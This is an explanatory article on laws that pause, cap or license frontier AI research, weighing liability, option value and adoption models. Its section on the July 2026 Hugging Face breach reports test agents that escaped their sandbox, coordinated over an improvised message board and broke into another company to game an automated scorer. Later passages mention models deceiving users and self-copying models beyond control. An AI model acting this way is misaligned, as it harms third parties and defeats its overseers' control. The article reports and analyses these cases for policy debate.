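# Laws that restrict or delay machine learning research before harm becomes irreversible

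## What would a law that slows AI research do, and where did the idea come from?

Laws that slow AI research forbid, cap or delay some of the work of building more capable AI models, before a finished product causes harm. Supporters argue that some of the possible damage could not be undone, so a law that applied only afterwards would come too late. Opponents reply that nobody can say precisely what such a law would forbid, that officials would struggle to enforce it, and that society would lose useful science. No government has yet banned superintelligence, the usual name for AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. But in September 2026 lawmakers in Washington and London introduced bills to ban it, and that month the heads of the largest AI companies called for a slower pace.

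### From chips to release

The proposals differ mainly in which step of a model's development they would interrupt. A developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) starts with tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres and with data that includes text, code, images and output from older models. In the training run, software feeds the data through the model and adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts well. In a further phase, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and the software strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. Staff then test the model, sometimes with its safeguards off to find the limits of what it can do. They also use it inside the company to write code and run experiments for its successor. Finally, the company releases the model, either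 by running it on its own machines to answer customers' requests (running a finished model is called inference) or by publishing the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run a copy.

Legislators could intervene at any of these points. Chips and data centres are physical and hard to hide, so officials can count them. Training runs use measurable amounts of computing power, or compute, so a law can set a threshold in arithmetic operations, such as 10^25. Research and publication are much harder to regulate, because a short paper may be enough to describe a training method that lets other developers get the same capability from less compute. The public can't see how developers use their own models internally, so a regulator would need inspectors on site.

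Release is the easiest stage to monitor, and the US government has already intervened at that stage. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers. In *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, Nolan (2026) wrote that these restrictions came with few rules and little transparency. Developers also spread safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio's panel, called this strategy defence-in-depth, meaning that if one safeguard fails, another may still hold.

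### Bans, pauses, waiting periods, caps and licences

A ban has no end date, and only a new law can lift it. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to permanently ban companies from developing or deploying superintelligence, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

A pause, or moratorium, stops a defined activity until a set date or until some condition is met. The best-known proposal, from 2023, was for a six-month pause. A newer one comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI might advance. Its paper *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that the government could order companies to use all their compute for inference for outside customers, leaving none for training. The paper concedes that companies could still stockpile training data for when the pause ends and keep making inference cheaper.

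A waiting period allows every step of AI development but requires a delay between two of them. The AI Futures Project would bar companies from using a model for AI research until, say, nine months after its training ended. A model that finished training in January could serve customers in February but could not help build its successor until October. The public would probably have access to each model before companies used it for research. The rule also has a political advantage. It burdens companies most if AI speeds up AI research, so people who doubt that this will happen have less reason to object.

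Compute caps limit either the amount of computation in a single training run or the share of a company's computing power that can go toward making models more capable. The same group gives the example of requiring a company to use at least 70 percent of its compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it must publish. That leaves at most 5 percent for making models more capable, or 5,000 chips for a company with 100,000.

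Licensing makes an activity unlawful until an authority, or an assessor it trusts, approves it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has floated something close to this. According to The Indian Express's summary, a model would have to pass a series of checkpoints, each requiring certificates of alignment (roughly, evidence that it does what its makers intend) to match its capabilities. The AI Futures Project prefers a kind of continuing approval, in which outside assessors with employee-level access estimate how dangerous each company's work is and the government sets a ceiling. Its illustrative ceiling is a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. The group admits that this is far higher than the American aviation rule allows, which is one chance in a billion of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. It reached its figure by assuming, for illustration,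 that AI development at full speed would carry a 75 percent chance of irreversible AI takeover, and that regulation could reduce this to around 40 percent.

"Pacing the frontier", the slogan of 2026, means slowing how fast the most capable models improve without stopping all training. A waiting period, a cap or a licence could do that.

### Relinquishment, and the letter of 2023

The idea of limiting research is older than today's AI models. In 2000 Bill Joy, a cofounder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, which he feared might produce things that copy themselves out of control. Joy (2000) considered two ways to escape the danger, settling other planets and building defensive shields. He rejected both, and thought the shields would be at least as dangerous as what they guarded against. The option he had left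 was "relinquishment", by which he meant limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's precedent was the unilateral American decision to give up biological weapons. Such weapons took enormous effort to create, but others could then duplicate them easily, so the United States was safer if it never did the work. The argument applies well to model weights, which are expensive to produce and easy to copy. Joy also saw a problem that has followed the idea ever since, which is that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear research had been easier to verify because military and civilian uses separated fairly well and instruments could detect radioactivity, but the new technologies were commercial from the start. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, replied that the developments were inevitable. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil,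 2000) proposed ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead.

For years afterwards, mostly academics discussed the question. By 2015 their proposals for how society should respond fell into five groups: do nothing, integrate intelligent machines into existing legal and economic institutions, regulate the research, merge with the machines, or give up the research altogether. Doing nothing was harder to defend than it sounds, because it required confidence that human-level AI was very remote, harmless, or impossible to prepare for usefully, or that human extinction would not matter. A few writers did argue for that last position.

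The idea reached a wide public in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts were to use the time to write shared safety protocols. More than 30,000 people signed, including Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Elon Musk.

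The companies did not pause. Google announced in May 2023 that it was training Gemini, which it later presented as stronger than GPT-4, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A year after the letter, its organisers observed that the industry had instead spent vast sums on infrastructure for ever larger training runs.

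Altman had complained, with some justification, that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. An inspector cannot measure whether a system is "more powerful than GPT-4", so the organisers suggested using the amount of computation in a training run as a proxy. Bill Gates doubted that asking one group to stop would solve anything. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of halting the work, thought six months was far too short. Others, including the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru, objected that the letter drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

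The Future of Life Institute tried again in October 2025 with a much shorter text. Its signatories, including Richard Branson and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, asked for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. Because the text included conditions for lifting the prohibition, it described an open-ended pause more than a ban. The lack of detail again drew criticism. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* recorded that Dean Ball, a policy analyst, and others faulted the statement for leaving out how a moratorium would work. The writer Scott Alexander answered that a public consensus can motivate people to work out the details. Nine months later Ball, by then at OpenAI, signed a letter asking for work on those details.

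### The breach at Hugging Face

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic called for a globally coordinated mechanism for pausing AI development. It was the first leading laboratory to do so explicitly, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The company reported that its Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of its code, and warned that AI might be nearing recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors.

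In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) can break into software. The company had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. It had also set up the test machines to keep the agents off the open internet, but the agents got out anyway. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents with separate assignments improvised a message board to share their discoveries, and went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No person directed them to do this. An investigation by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, found that 1,200 agents used the board, sending 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Forlini's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports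 on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

METR and Redwood found that the agents could already produce the answers to their test by cheating, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept those answers as honest. Early reports had said that the agents were stealing the answers. OpenAI added that its scorer never made the check the agents were trying to get past, so the break-in gained them no marks.

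Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion on its own and announced it on 16 July, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarms went off on 19 July. The company traced the activity to its own test the next day and said so publicly on 21 July, in OpenAI (2026). One of its teams had noticed agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not grasp what it meant.

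The damage was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and it rebuilt the affected machines. The agents had also compromised part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and entered four accounts on other services, though OpenAI's customers lost nothing. All the known damage could be repaired, so the case is weak evidence of irreversible harm. It is much stronger evidence that harm can start before a model is released, because the model that led the attack was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. A law that applied only at release would not have covered it.

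### From the employees' letter to the bills

A week after OpenAI's admission, on 28 July, employees of the leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the means of slowing down together do not exist. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording.

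The first count was 1,224 signatures, and Willison later gave 1,324. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprinted a rough tally that put the signers at 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. The signers were a small minority of employees, but an unusually senior one. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favours much stronger measures, thought the letter far too soft. He argued that experts disagree over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilisation or one above 90 percent, and that a bridge would close at once if its engineers were split like that over whether it would collapse.

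OpenAI called the July breach a "warning shot" in its August report. A week later, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws used the same words in New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for a slower pace, both because AI was playing a growing part in building the next AI and because of the breach. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over machines across the whole internet. He insisted that pacing does not mean halting training. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. By then, OpenAI had paused training of its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, for a little over two weeks, The Indian Express reported.

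President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax", and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, but members of both parties had bills ready. WLRN listed two that date from 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission: the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development in response to an imminent catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act. Two days is little time to write a bill, so the drafting had probably begun before the breach became public. Sanders and Casar introduced their ban on 23 September, and the British MP Alex Sobel brought a private member's bill against superintelligence to Parliament the same month.

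## Why restrict research before any harm has occurred?

The law usually lets people take risks and makes them pay for what they break. Anyone who wants it to stop AI research in advance has to explain why that is not good enough here. The explanation has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could do harm that nobody could undo or pay for.
2. The threat of lawsuits will not make developers careful enough to prevent it.
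3. Society will learn more about the danger, and until then it should avoid steps it cannot take back.
4. By the time the danger is obvious, governments may have lost the power to stop it.

People can accept some of these without the others. An economist might grant the second and still want safety rules instead of a halt.

### Harm that nobody could undo

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who favour a halt, sort the dangers of AI by whether humanity would recover. They think people could probably survive economic upheaval, AI-assisted cyberattacks, new biological weapons and even wars that AI helped to start. They doubt that people could recover from AI systems capable of permanently taking power from humanity. Such systems might kill everyone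 on purpose to stop people from building rivals, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

Part of the evidence Scher and colleagues give is expert opinion. In a 2023 survey of researchers from the top AI conferences, 38 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 percent or more if AI came to outperform people at every task. Bengio has estimated 20 percent, and Amodei 10 to 25 percent. These are guesses, since there are no past cases to check them against. The rest of the evidence is that current models misbehave. Users can still get around models' safeguards through conversation, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and deceive their users. This is good evidence that current training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want. That AI could take over is a much larger claim, which Scher and colleagues support with general intuitions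 but do not fully defend.

Supporters of early restrictions argue that they don't need certainty of harm to justify them. They point out that the nuclear industry already takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely than 10 percent and would kill far fewer people than an AI catastrophe could.

### When lawsuits are enough

Steven Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002) gives a simple example of how liability can work well. An accident would cost its victims 100. If the injurer takes no precautions, the accident has a 15 percent chance of happening. Spending 3 on precautions cuts the chance to 10 percent, and spending 6 cuts it to 8 percent. Adding the cost of precautions to the expected loss gives totals of 15, 13 and 14, so society does best when the injurer spends 3. Under strict liability, where injurers pay for all the harm they cause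 whether or not they were careless, the injurer faces the same totals and so chooses to spend 3, without any official having to know anything about precautions.

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) argues that whether liability works better than safety regulation depends on four things: whether injurers can pay for the harm, whether anyone will sue them, whether they or the authorities know more about the risk, and what each system costs to run.

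Suppose the injurer in the example owns only 40. A court can't collect more than that, so the injurer's expected costs are now 6 with no precautions, 7 with moderate ones and 9.2 with the most expensive. The injurer therefore takes no precautions, and with these figures the same is true of any injurer worth less than 60.

The largest AI developers can pay for far more damage than most defendants can. OpenAI could presumably have covered Hugging Face's losses in July many times over, and liability should work for harm on that scale. A pandemic started by an AI-designed pathogen could cost more than any company is worth, and after an extinction there would be no plaintiff or court. Shavell's condition is therefore met by definition for the harm in the first premise, but not for most of the harm AI has done so far.

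Escaping a lawsuit has the same effect as being unable to pay. If the injurer has plenty of money but victims sue only half the time, its expected costs are 7.5, 8 and 10, and again it takes no precautions. Courts could correct for this by doubling the damages, as long as the injurer could pay them. The public learned who was behind the July break-in because OpenAI admitted it. A less candid developer might have gone unidentified for much longer.

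Once a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people may hold copies, and victims would have trouble proving which copy caused the harm. Liability is even harder to apply to research. A paper on a better training method could help a stranger build a dangerous model years later, and it is hard to imagine a court holding the researchers who wrote it liable. Lawmakers who want to influence research itself therefore can't rely on liability.

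The case for regulation is weakest on the question of who understands the risk. Liability lets the people who take the risk choose the precautions, which makes sense if they understand it best. AI developers know much more about their models than officials do. But models may have capabilities that even their makers don't notice at first, as the legal scholars Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock point out in *Radical Optionality* (2026). OpenAI's leaders, for instance, missed the early signs of the July breach. When neither side understands the risk, companies can't weigh a liability they don't foresee, and officials who write detailed rules will probably write the wrong ones. This is a strong argument for making companies report what they find, but a much weaker one for letting officials decide which experiments to stop.

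A regulator has to spend money watching everyone all the time, whereas courts spend most of their money after something has gone wrong. Watching frontier developers would be cheap because there are so few of them. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months. Policing every laboratory that might discover a better algorithm would cost far more.

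Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, concluded that neither liability nor regulation is always better and that society usually gains from using both. Regulation in that paper meant a required level of safety, so a factory that installs the required filter may keep producing. Shavell's conditions support a ban only if no available precaution works, which leaves only the amount of the activity to control. Scher and colleagues add this premise, arguing that nobody, including regulators, knows how to make a superintelligence share human values, and so there is nothing for a licence to certify. Someone who thinks partial safeguards help could read the same four conditions as a case for licensing.

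### What waiting is worth

Economists worked out the third premise for land. In 1974 Claude Henry and, separately, Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how a planner should treat a decision that nobody can reverse, such as building on a wilderness. Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, restate the model in simple terms. There are two periods, and building in either of them is permanent. The planner knows what the land is worth in the first period, wild or developed, but not in the second. Now suppose that the planner will find out before the second period starts. If the land is still wild, the planner can pick whichever use has turned out better. If it is already under concrete, the news is useless. The prospect of learning therefore makes it more attractive to leave the land alone and does nothing for the value of building. The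 difference is the option value:

$$OV = E[\max(W, D)] - \max(E[W], E[D])$$

Here W and D are the second-period benefits of wild and developed land, and E is the average over everything the planner thinks might happen. The first term is the average result of choosing after learning, and the second is the result of choosing without learning. The first can't be smaller than the second, so option value is never negative.

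Option value can be modest, however. Fisher and Hanemann's example, partly hypothetical, is a patch of Mexican mountainside where a wild relative of corn grows. They put the expected future benefit of developing the land at $3.111 billion and that of preserving it at $0.763 billion. The option value came to $0.328 billion, so developing at once was worthwhile if its immediate benefits exceeded those of preservation by more than that amount. In a case like this, option value changes only close decisions.

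The same reasoning applies to technology. Suppose a new technology has a 0.9 probability of being harmless, in which case it yields a benefit of 10 in each of two periods. Otherwise, it does irreversible harm of 100.

| Choice | If harmless (0.9) | If harmful (0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go ahead now | 20 | −100 | 8 |
| Wait one period, learn the truth, then decide | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Wait one period, learn nothing, go ahead anyway | 10 | −100 | −1 |
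| Go ahead now, with harm that can be stopped at 30 | 20 | −30 | 15 |

Waiting gives up a period of benefits but is still worth 9, against 8 for going ahead at once, provided that the planner then knows the truth. Real tests miss some harms, so let d be the probability that waiting exposes a harmful technology, and suppose that the planner goes ahead whenever nothing turns up. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 100, or 10d − 1, which is more than 8 only when d is above 0.9. If a test catches half of all harmful technologies, waiting is worth 4, half the value of going ahead at once. *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes the extreme case, in which delay gains nothing because more time can't resolve the ignorance.

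The result also depends heavily on the harm being irreversible. If society could stop the damage at 30, going ahead would be worth 15, and even a perfect test wouldn't justify waiting.

If the harm is 1,000 instead of 100, going ahead now is worth −82, so nobody should do it. A planner who waits should go ahead afterwards only if d is above 0.91, and should otherwise abandon the technology permanently. Advocates concerned about extinction are therefore arguing for a halt that lasts until the tests are good enough, however long that takes. The 2025 statement on superintelligence included a condition of this kind. The 2023 letter called for a pause of at least six months, but this arithmetic doesn't support any particular number of months.

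Fisher and Hanemann also assume that the planner learns just as much without building, which fits AI badly. Botanists can study a wild plant without bulldozing its habitat, but AI researchers learn a great deal about dangerous behaviour by building models and running them. The July breach came out of a safety test. If a halt on new models also stopped this learning, d would be low and waiting would achieve little. Researchers could still study existing models, which Scher and colleagues would leave in use.

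### Why the prospect of learning can favour going ahead

In the land model, the choice is all or nothing. But many dangers build up gradually, and society can cut back later if it learns that the danger is serious. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) studied this situation in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, with carbon dioxide as their main example. They compared two societies that face the same risk today, only one of which expects scientists to learn more about it, to see whether the one that expects to learn more should consume less now.

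If a society expects to know more about the danger later, it can expect to be better off on average, because it will be able to match its efforts to the real danger. That gives it less reason to make sacrifices today. But its future also depends more on what scientists find, so a careful society has more reason to make sacrifices now in case the findings are bad.

The second effect outweighs the first only if what economists call prudence (P) is more than twice as large as risk aversion (A). If v is the benefit that people get from consumption, A = −v″/v′ measures how much they dislike a gamble, and P = −v‴/v″ measures how much more they save when their future income becomes riskier. In the family of benefit functions that economists use most, P > 2A only if relative risk aversion is below 1. Published estimates of relative risk aversion range from 0.1 to 100.

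In one simulation, Gollier and colleagues set relative risk aversion at 0.5, and the prospect of learning cut early consumption from 10 to 4. When they also assumed that society couldn't remove pollution already emitted, consumption fell below 2. With relative risk aversion at 2, the prospect of learning raised early consumption without that assumption. With the assumption, the effect went up in some ranges and down in others. They concluded that irreversibility by itself favours caution, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry had found, but that the other effects may outweigh it.

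Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) replied in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that the condition is sufficient for caution but not necessary, so caution may still be right when it fails. They thought the true exceptions were rare and probably unimportant in practice. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about dangers that really are irreversible, because for those Gollier and colleagues had proved only that their condition was sufficient. So a legislator can't conclude that research should be restricted now just because we will know more later; it depends on the details of the case.

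AI research resembles the gradual model because people can choose how much of it to do. Chips, methods and trained models accumulate, and a government could let them accumulate and restrict research only when it saw real danger. This strategy, which Gollier and colleagues call "learn then act", works only if the government can still act once it has learned of the danger.

### How governments could lose the power to act

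Peter Barnett, a colleague of Scher's, examines how that power could disappear in *The Closing Window* (2026). Barnett describes a system that governments might one day want, in which they would ban training runs above a compute threshold, gather AI chips into data centres that inspectors could monitor, and restrict research that would make the threshold useless. Each country would let its rivals check that it was complying. The paper lists, in four groups, 15 developments that would make this system harder or impossible to run, and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

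| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Ways to fool chip monitoring |
| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI and longer inference | Training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that runs on its own | | |
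| Politics | | Society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change | Company lobbying; refusal of inspections; weak deterrence |

For now, most AI hardware is fairly easy to find, because a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips and most of those chips are in a fairly small number of large data centres. But there are no records of smuggled chips, and governments that expect a ban might hide some of theirs. Recovering thousands of chips from secret sites would be difficult but conceivable. If somebody found a way to fool the monitoring equipment, governments could use cruder methods, such as switching the chips off and letting inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose the use of existing models as well.

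The threshold group concerns how much compute a dangerous model requires. As algorithms improve, developers need less compute for the same result, so a fixed threshold becomes less strict over time. If a single consumer graphics card were ever enough, governments could no longer control development by restricting compute. Barnett rates this as almost impossible to reverse because nobody can make the world forget a published method. Methods for training one model across many small sites would also help people stay under the limit. Governments could respond by lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters or by watching internet traffic for suspicious transfers, but skilled opponents might evade both measures.

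Dangerous models rank worst, with all three entries in the top category. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the best open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Training also routinely leaves copies on many machines, so even an honest company couldn't prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy. For a dangerous model that can copy itself to new servers and keep running without people, Barnett cites a RAND report on last resorts such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even those might fail, because some data centres are shielded.

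Dependence on AI is harder to reverse than most political obstacles to restricting research. Voters can turn against companies they once admired, and the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections while deeply distrusting each other. But once hospitals, armies and pension funds rely on AI and on its continued improvement, restricting research causes visible losses from the first day.

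The ratings are Barnett's judgements, not measurements, and "catastrophically dangerous" is very broad. It covers any model that could cause a catastrophe directly, any that could substantially help to develop such a model, and any that someone could modify to do either. Barnett treats existing models as outside the definition, but Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so some existing models may already be able to give that kind of substantial help.

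Barnett admits that none of these pathways has a clear point of no return. Nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Barnett concludes that governments should act early, since they may only recognise the threshold after crossing it. This reasoning is sound but limited. If governments can't see the threshold in advance, the same argument applied five years ago and will apply five years from now, so a government can't use it to decide when to start or how much to give up.

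### Precaution has irreversible costs too

In 1992, governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted a version of international law's precautionary principle. It holds that where serious or irreversible damage threatens, they should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse to postpone cost-effective measures. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Cass Sunstein (2002) called weak versions like this one sensible but objected to the strong version, which forbids an activity until somebody proves it safe. Because regulation also carries risks, a strict reading would forbid both the activity and the regulation, and so give no guidance.

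Precautions can cause irreversible losses too. Money spent on pollution controls cannot be recovered if the pollution turns out to be harmless, a point that Gollier and colleagues credit to the economist Charles Kolstad. Winter and Bullock argue that excessive regulation made nuclear power uncompetitive and that air pollution from other fuels has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people who would otherwise have lived longer. If AI would speed up the search for medicines, a pause would also lead to early deaths, though nobody could identify the victims. In the worked example with a perfect test, waiting was worth 9 and going ahead was worth 8, so any additional permanent loss greater than 1 during the wait would make going ahead the better choice.

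In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) recommends that regulators buy an "option" to prevent an irreversible harm later if they don't know how large or likely it is. The term implies that they should consider the option's price. For catastrophes, Sunstein would go further and take special precautions against the worst case. One reason, given in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), is that politicians tend to put off measures whose costs fall now and whose benefits arrive long after they have left office.

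Winter and Bullock propose creating this option through "radical optionality", under which governments would avoid heavy restrictions for now and spend almost without limit on becoming able to regulate well. Companies would have to report what their models can do, and outside auditors would check the reports. Employees could warn the government about a serious danger without being fired, even if their employer had broken no law. Agencies would hire experts, run their own tests and practise sharing secrets safely. Legislatures could pass rules that take effect only when a stated trigger occurs.

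They defend the timing with four assumptions: that AI on the scale of the industrial revolution may arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that a technology with such military importance will need some government oversight, and that competent institutions take years to build. They want to start immediately because of the last assumption. Like Barnett, they expect that a government that began preparing only when the danger was unmistakable would probably be too late.

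They accept in theory that even a small chance of extinction could outweigh any finite benefit, but they doubt that governments can use this argument to decide what to do about AI. They point out that advanced AI might also prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, so the stakes may be unlimited on both sides, and that restrictions in democracies might leave the research to authoritarian states. Yet they use similar reasoning about public money. They think a measure with a 95 percent chance of being wasted is still worth paying for if it has a 5 percent chance of helping with the most important invention in history. They treat research differently from money because they think new technology has usually done more good than harm, which they openly call a rough rule of thumb.

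The plan has a gap, because reporting rules don't slow any of the five developments that Barnett considers almost impossible to reverse. These are better algorithms, new kinds of AI, the creation of dangerous models, and two forms of their release. Ordinary research and development can lead to all of them, so an agency might be well informed and still lose the chance to prevent them. Triggers written into law could help, but only if someone can measure the right thing in time, and Barnett doubts that current tests can determine how dangerous a model is. Winter and Bullock, writing in April 2026, before the Hugging Face breach, accept that preparation may stop being enough if dire risks appear.

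The two plans still overlap a good deal. Barnett doesn't recommend a halt today either, but recommends tracking chips, developing ways to monitor them, requiring companies to report capabilities and incidents, and talking to China. Barnett would also keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and would discourage direct sales of AI chips to small buyers, who would rent computing power from large data centres instead. Barnett calls the cost of these measures relatively small but does not estimate it.

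## How much delay is worth its cost?

Delaying AI deprives people of what it would have given them in the meantime, such as higher incomes, better medicines or extra years of life. Since 2023, several economists and one philosopher have built formal models that weigh this loss against the danger that a delay might avoid. The models give very different answers, and most of the numbers in them are guesses. But each answer comes from one or two assumptions that a legislator can understand and question.

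### Why a faster technology might deserve a slower start

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) describes an economy whose sectors each start with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, it causes damage in every sector that has adopted it, and some of those sectors can't switch back. In one of the paper's examples, schools might be unable to get rid of AI chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

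At the start nobody knows whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance of striking each year, so the longer nothing happens, the more confident people can be that nothing will. A planner who cares about everyone should let a sector switch once

$$\alpha Q_N - Q_O > \mu\lambda\eta\left[\frac{Q_O}{\rho-g_O} + \frac{(\delta-\alpha)Q_N}{\rho-g_N}\right]$$

The left side is what the sector gains now. Q_N and Q_O are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. The right side is the expected loss. μ is the probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The brackets contain what a stuck sector would lose, which is the output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage δ exceeds the new technology's benefits. These losses grow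 at the rates g_O and g_N and never end, and the planner discounts them at the rate ρ.

In one example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors that have switched to the new technology can't go back to the old one. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. If the new technology grows by 2.6 percent a year, the planner should take about 40 years to adopt it everywhere, and if it grows by 3.8 percent, almost 60 years.

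Faster growth can justify slower adoption because the damage in a stuck sector grows along with the technology. At 2.6 percent growth, the present value of all future damage is 71 times one year's damage, and at 3.8 percent it is 500 times. The benefits grow too, but most of them lie far in the future, so starting a few years later loses only a small share of them. The effect takes time to appear. With these figures, the planner would use the faster-growing technology in 5 percent of sectors after 20 years, compared with 3 percent for the slower one. After 40 years, the shares would be 30 percent for the faster technology and 78 percent for the slower one.

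The conclusion depends on the damage being permanent and growing with the technology's power. It is much weaker for harm that society can learn to contain, and Acemoglu and Lensman accept that faster adoption can be best if rules prevent misuse. The 60-year figure also comes from a growth rate only 0.2 percentage points below the discount rate, and when the rates are this close, small changes in either one have an enormous effect on the result.

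In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, unregulated firms adopt the technology too quickly because each one ignores part of the damage it does to others. A tax could correct this, but the government would usually have to know the damage in each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date. This would restrict how the technology is used, but no one in their model has to stop research.

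### When people learn by using AI

In that model, people learn of the danger as time passes, even if nobody uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes this one assumption. In its model, harm shows up only when people use AI, and wider use makes it more likely to show up in time.

There are two periods. Using AI everywhere brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI turns out to be harmful, does damage d, which is larger than b. The chance that it is harmful is μ. If society can withdraw AI after bad news, full use brings b − μd on average in the first period and (1 − μ)b in the second, which the planner multiplies by a discount factor β. The total is positive when

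$$\mu < \frac{(1+\beta)b}{d+\beta b}$$

(The draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs give a plus.) If b is 1, d is 4 and β is 0.9, a planner who could learn nothing would use AI only if the chance of harm were below 25 percent, while one who learns from use should try it at up to 39 percent. Above 25 percent, the second planner accepts an average loss in the first period in exchange for information. Under these assumptions, pausing to wait for evidence delays that evidence, because it comes from use.

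If society can't withdraw AI, a trial could do lasting harm. With the same numbers, an optimistic planner who sees a 20 percent chance of harm should begin at about 69 percent of full use instead of at full use. A moderately pessimistic planner who sees a 28 percent chance should begin at about 42 percent, although without the prospect of learning it would be best not to begin at all. If laboratories can discover the harm without any public use, the trial is unnecessary, and an optimist facing an irreversible choice has a reason to hold back until the results are in.

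Gans was writing mainly about job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks. Some of these harms depend on how millions of people change their behaviour, which no laboratory can reproduce, and society would survive them and could learn from them. An AI takeover is different because developers can look for warning signs in models they haven't released, as OpenAI's July test showed, and because nobody could apply the lessons afterwards. For that danger, the argument about learning supports longer testing before wide use, but not a ban on building new models, since a ban would leave no new models to test.

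### Speed limits for companies that know more than the regulator

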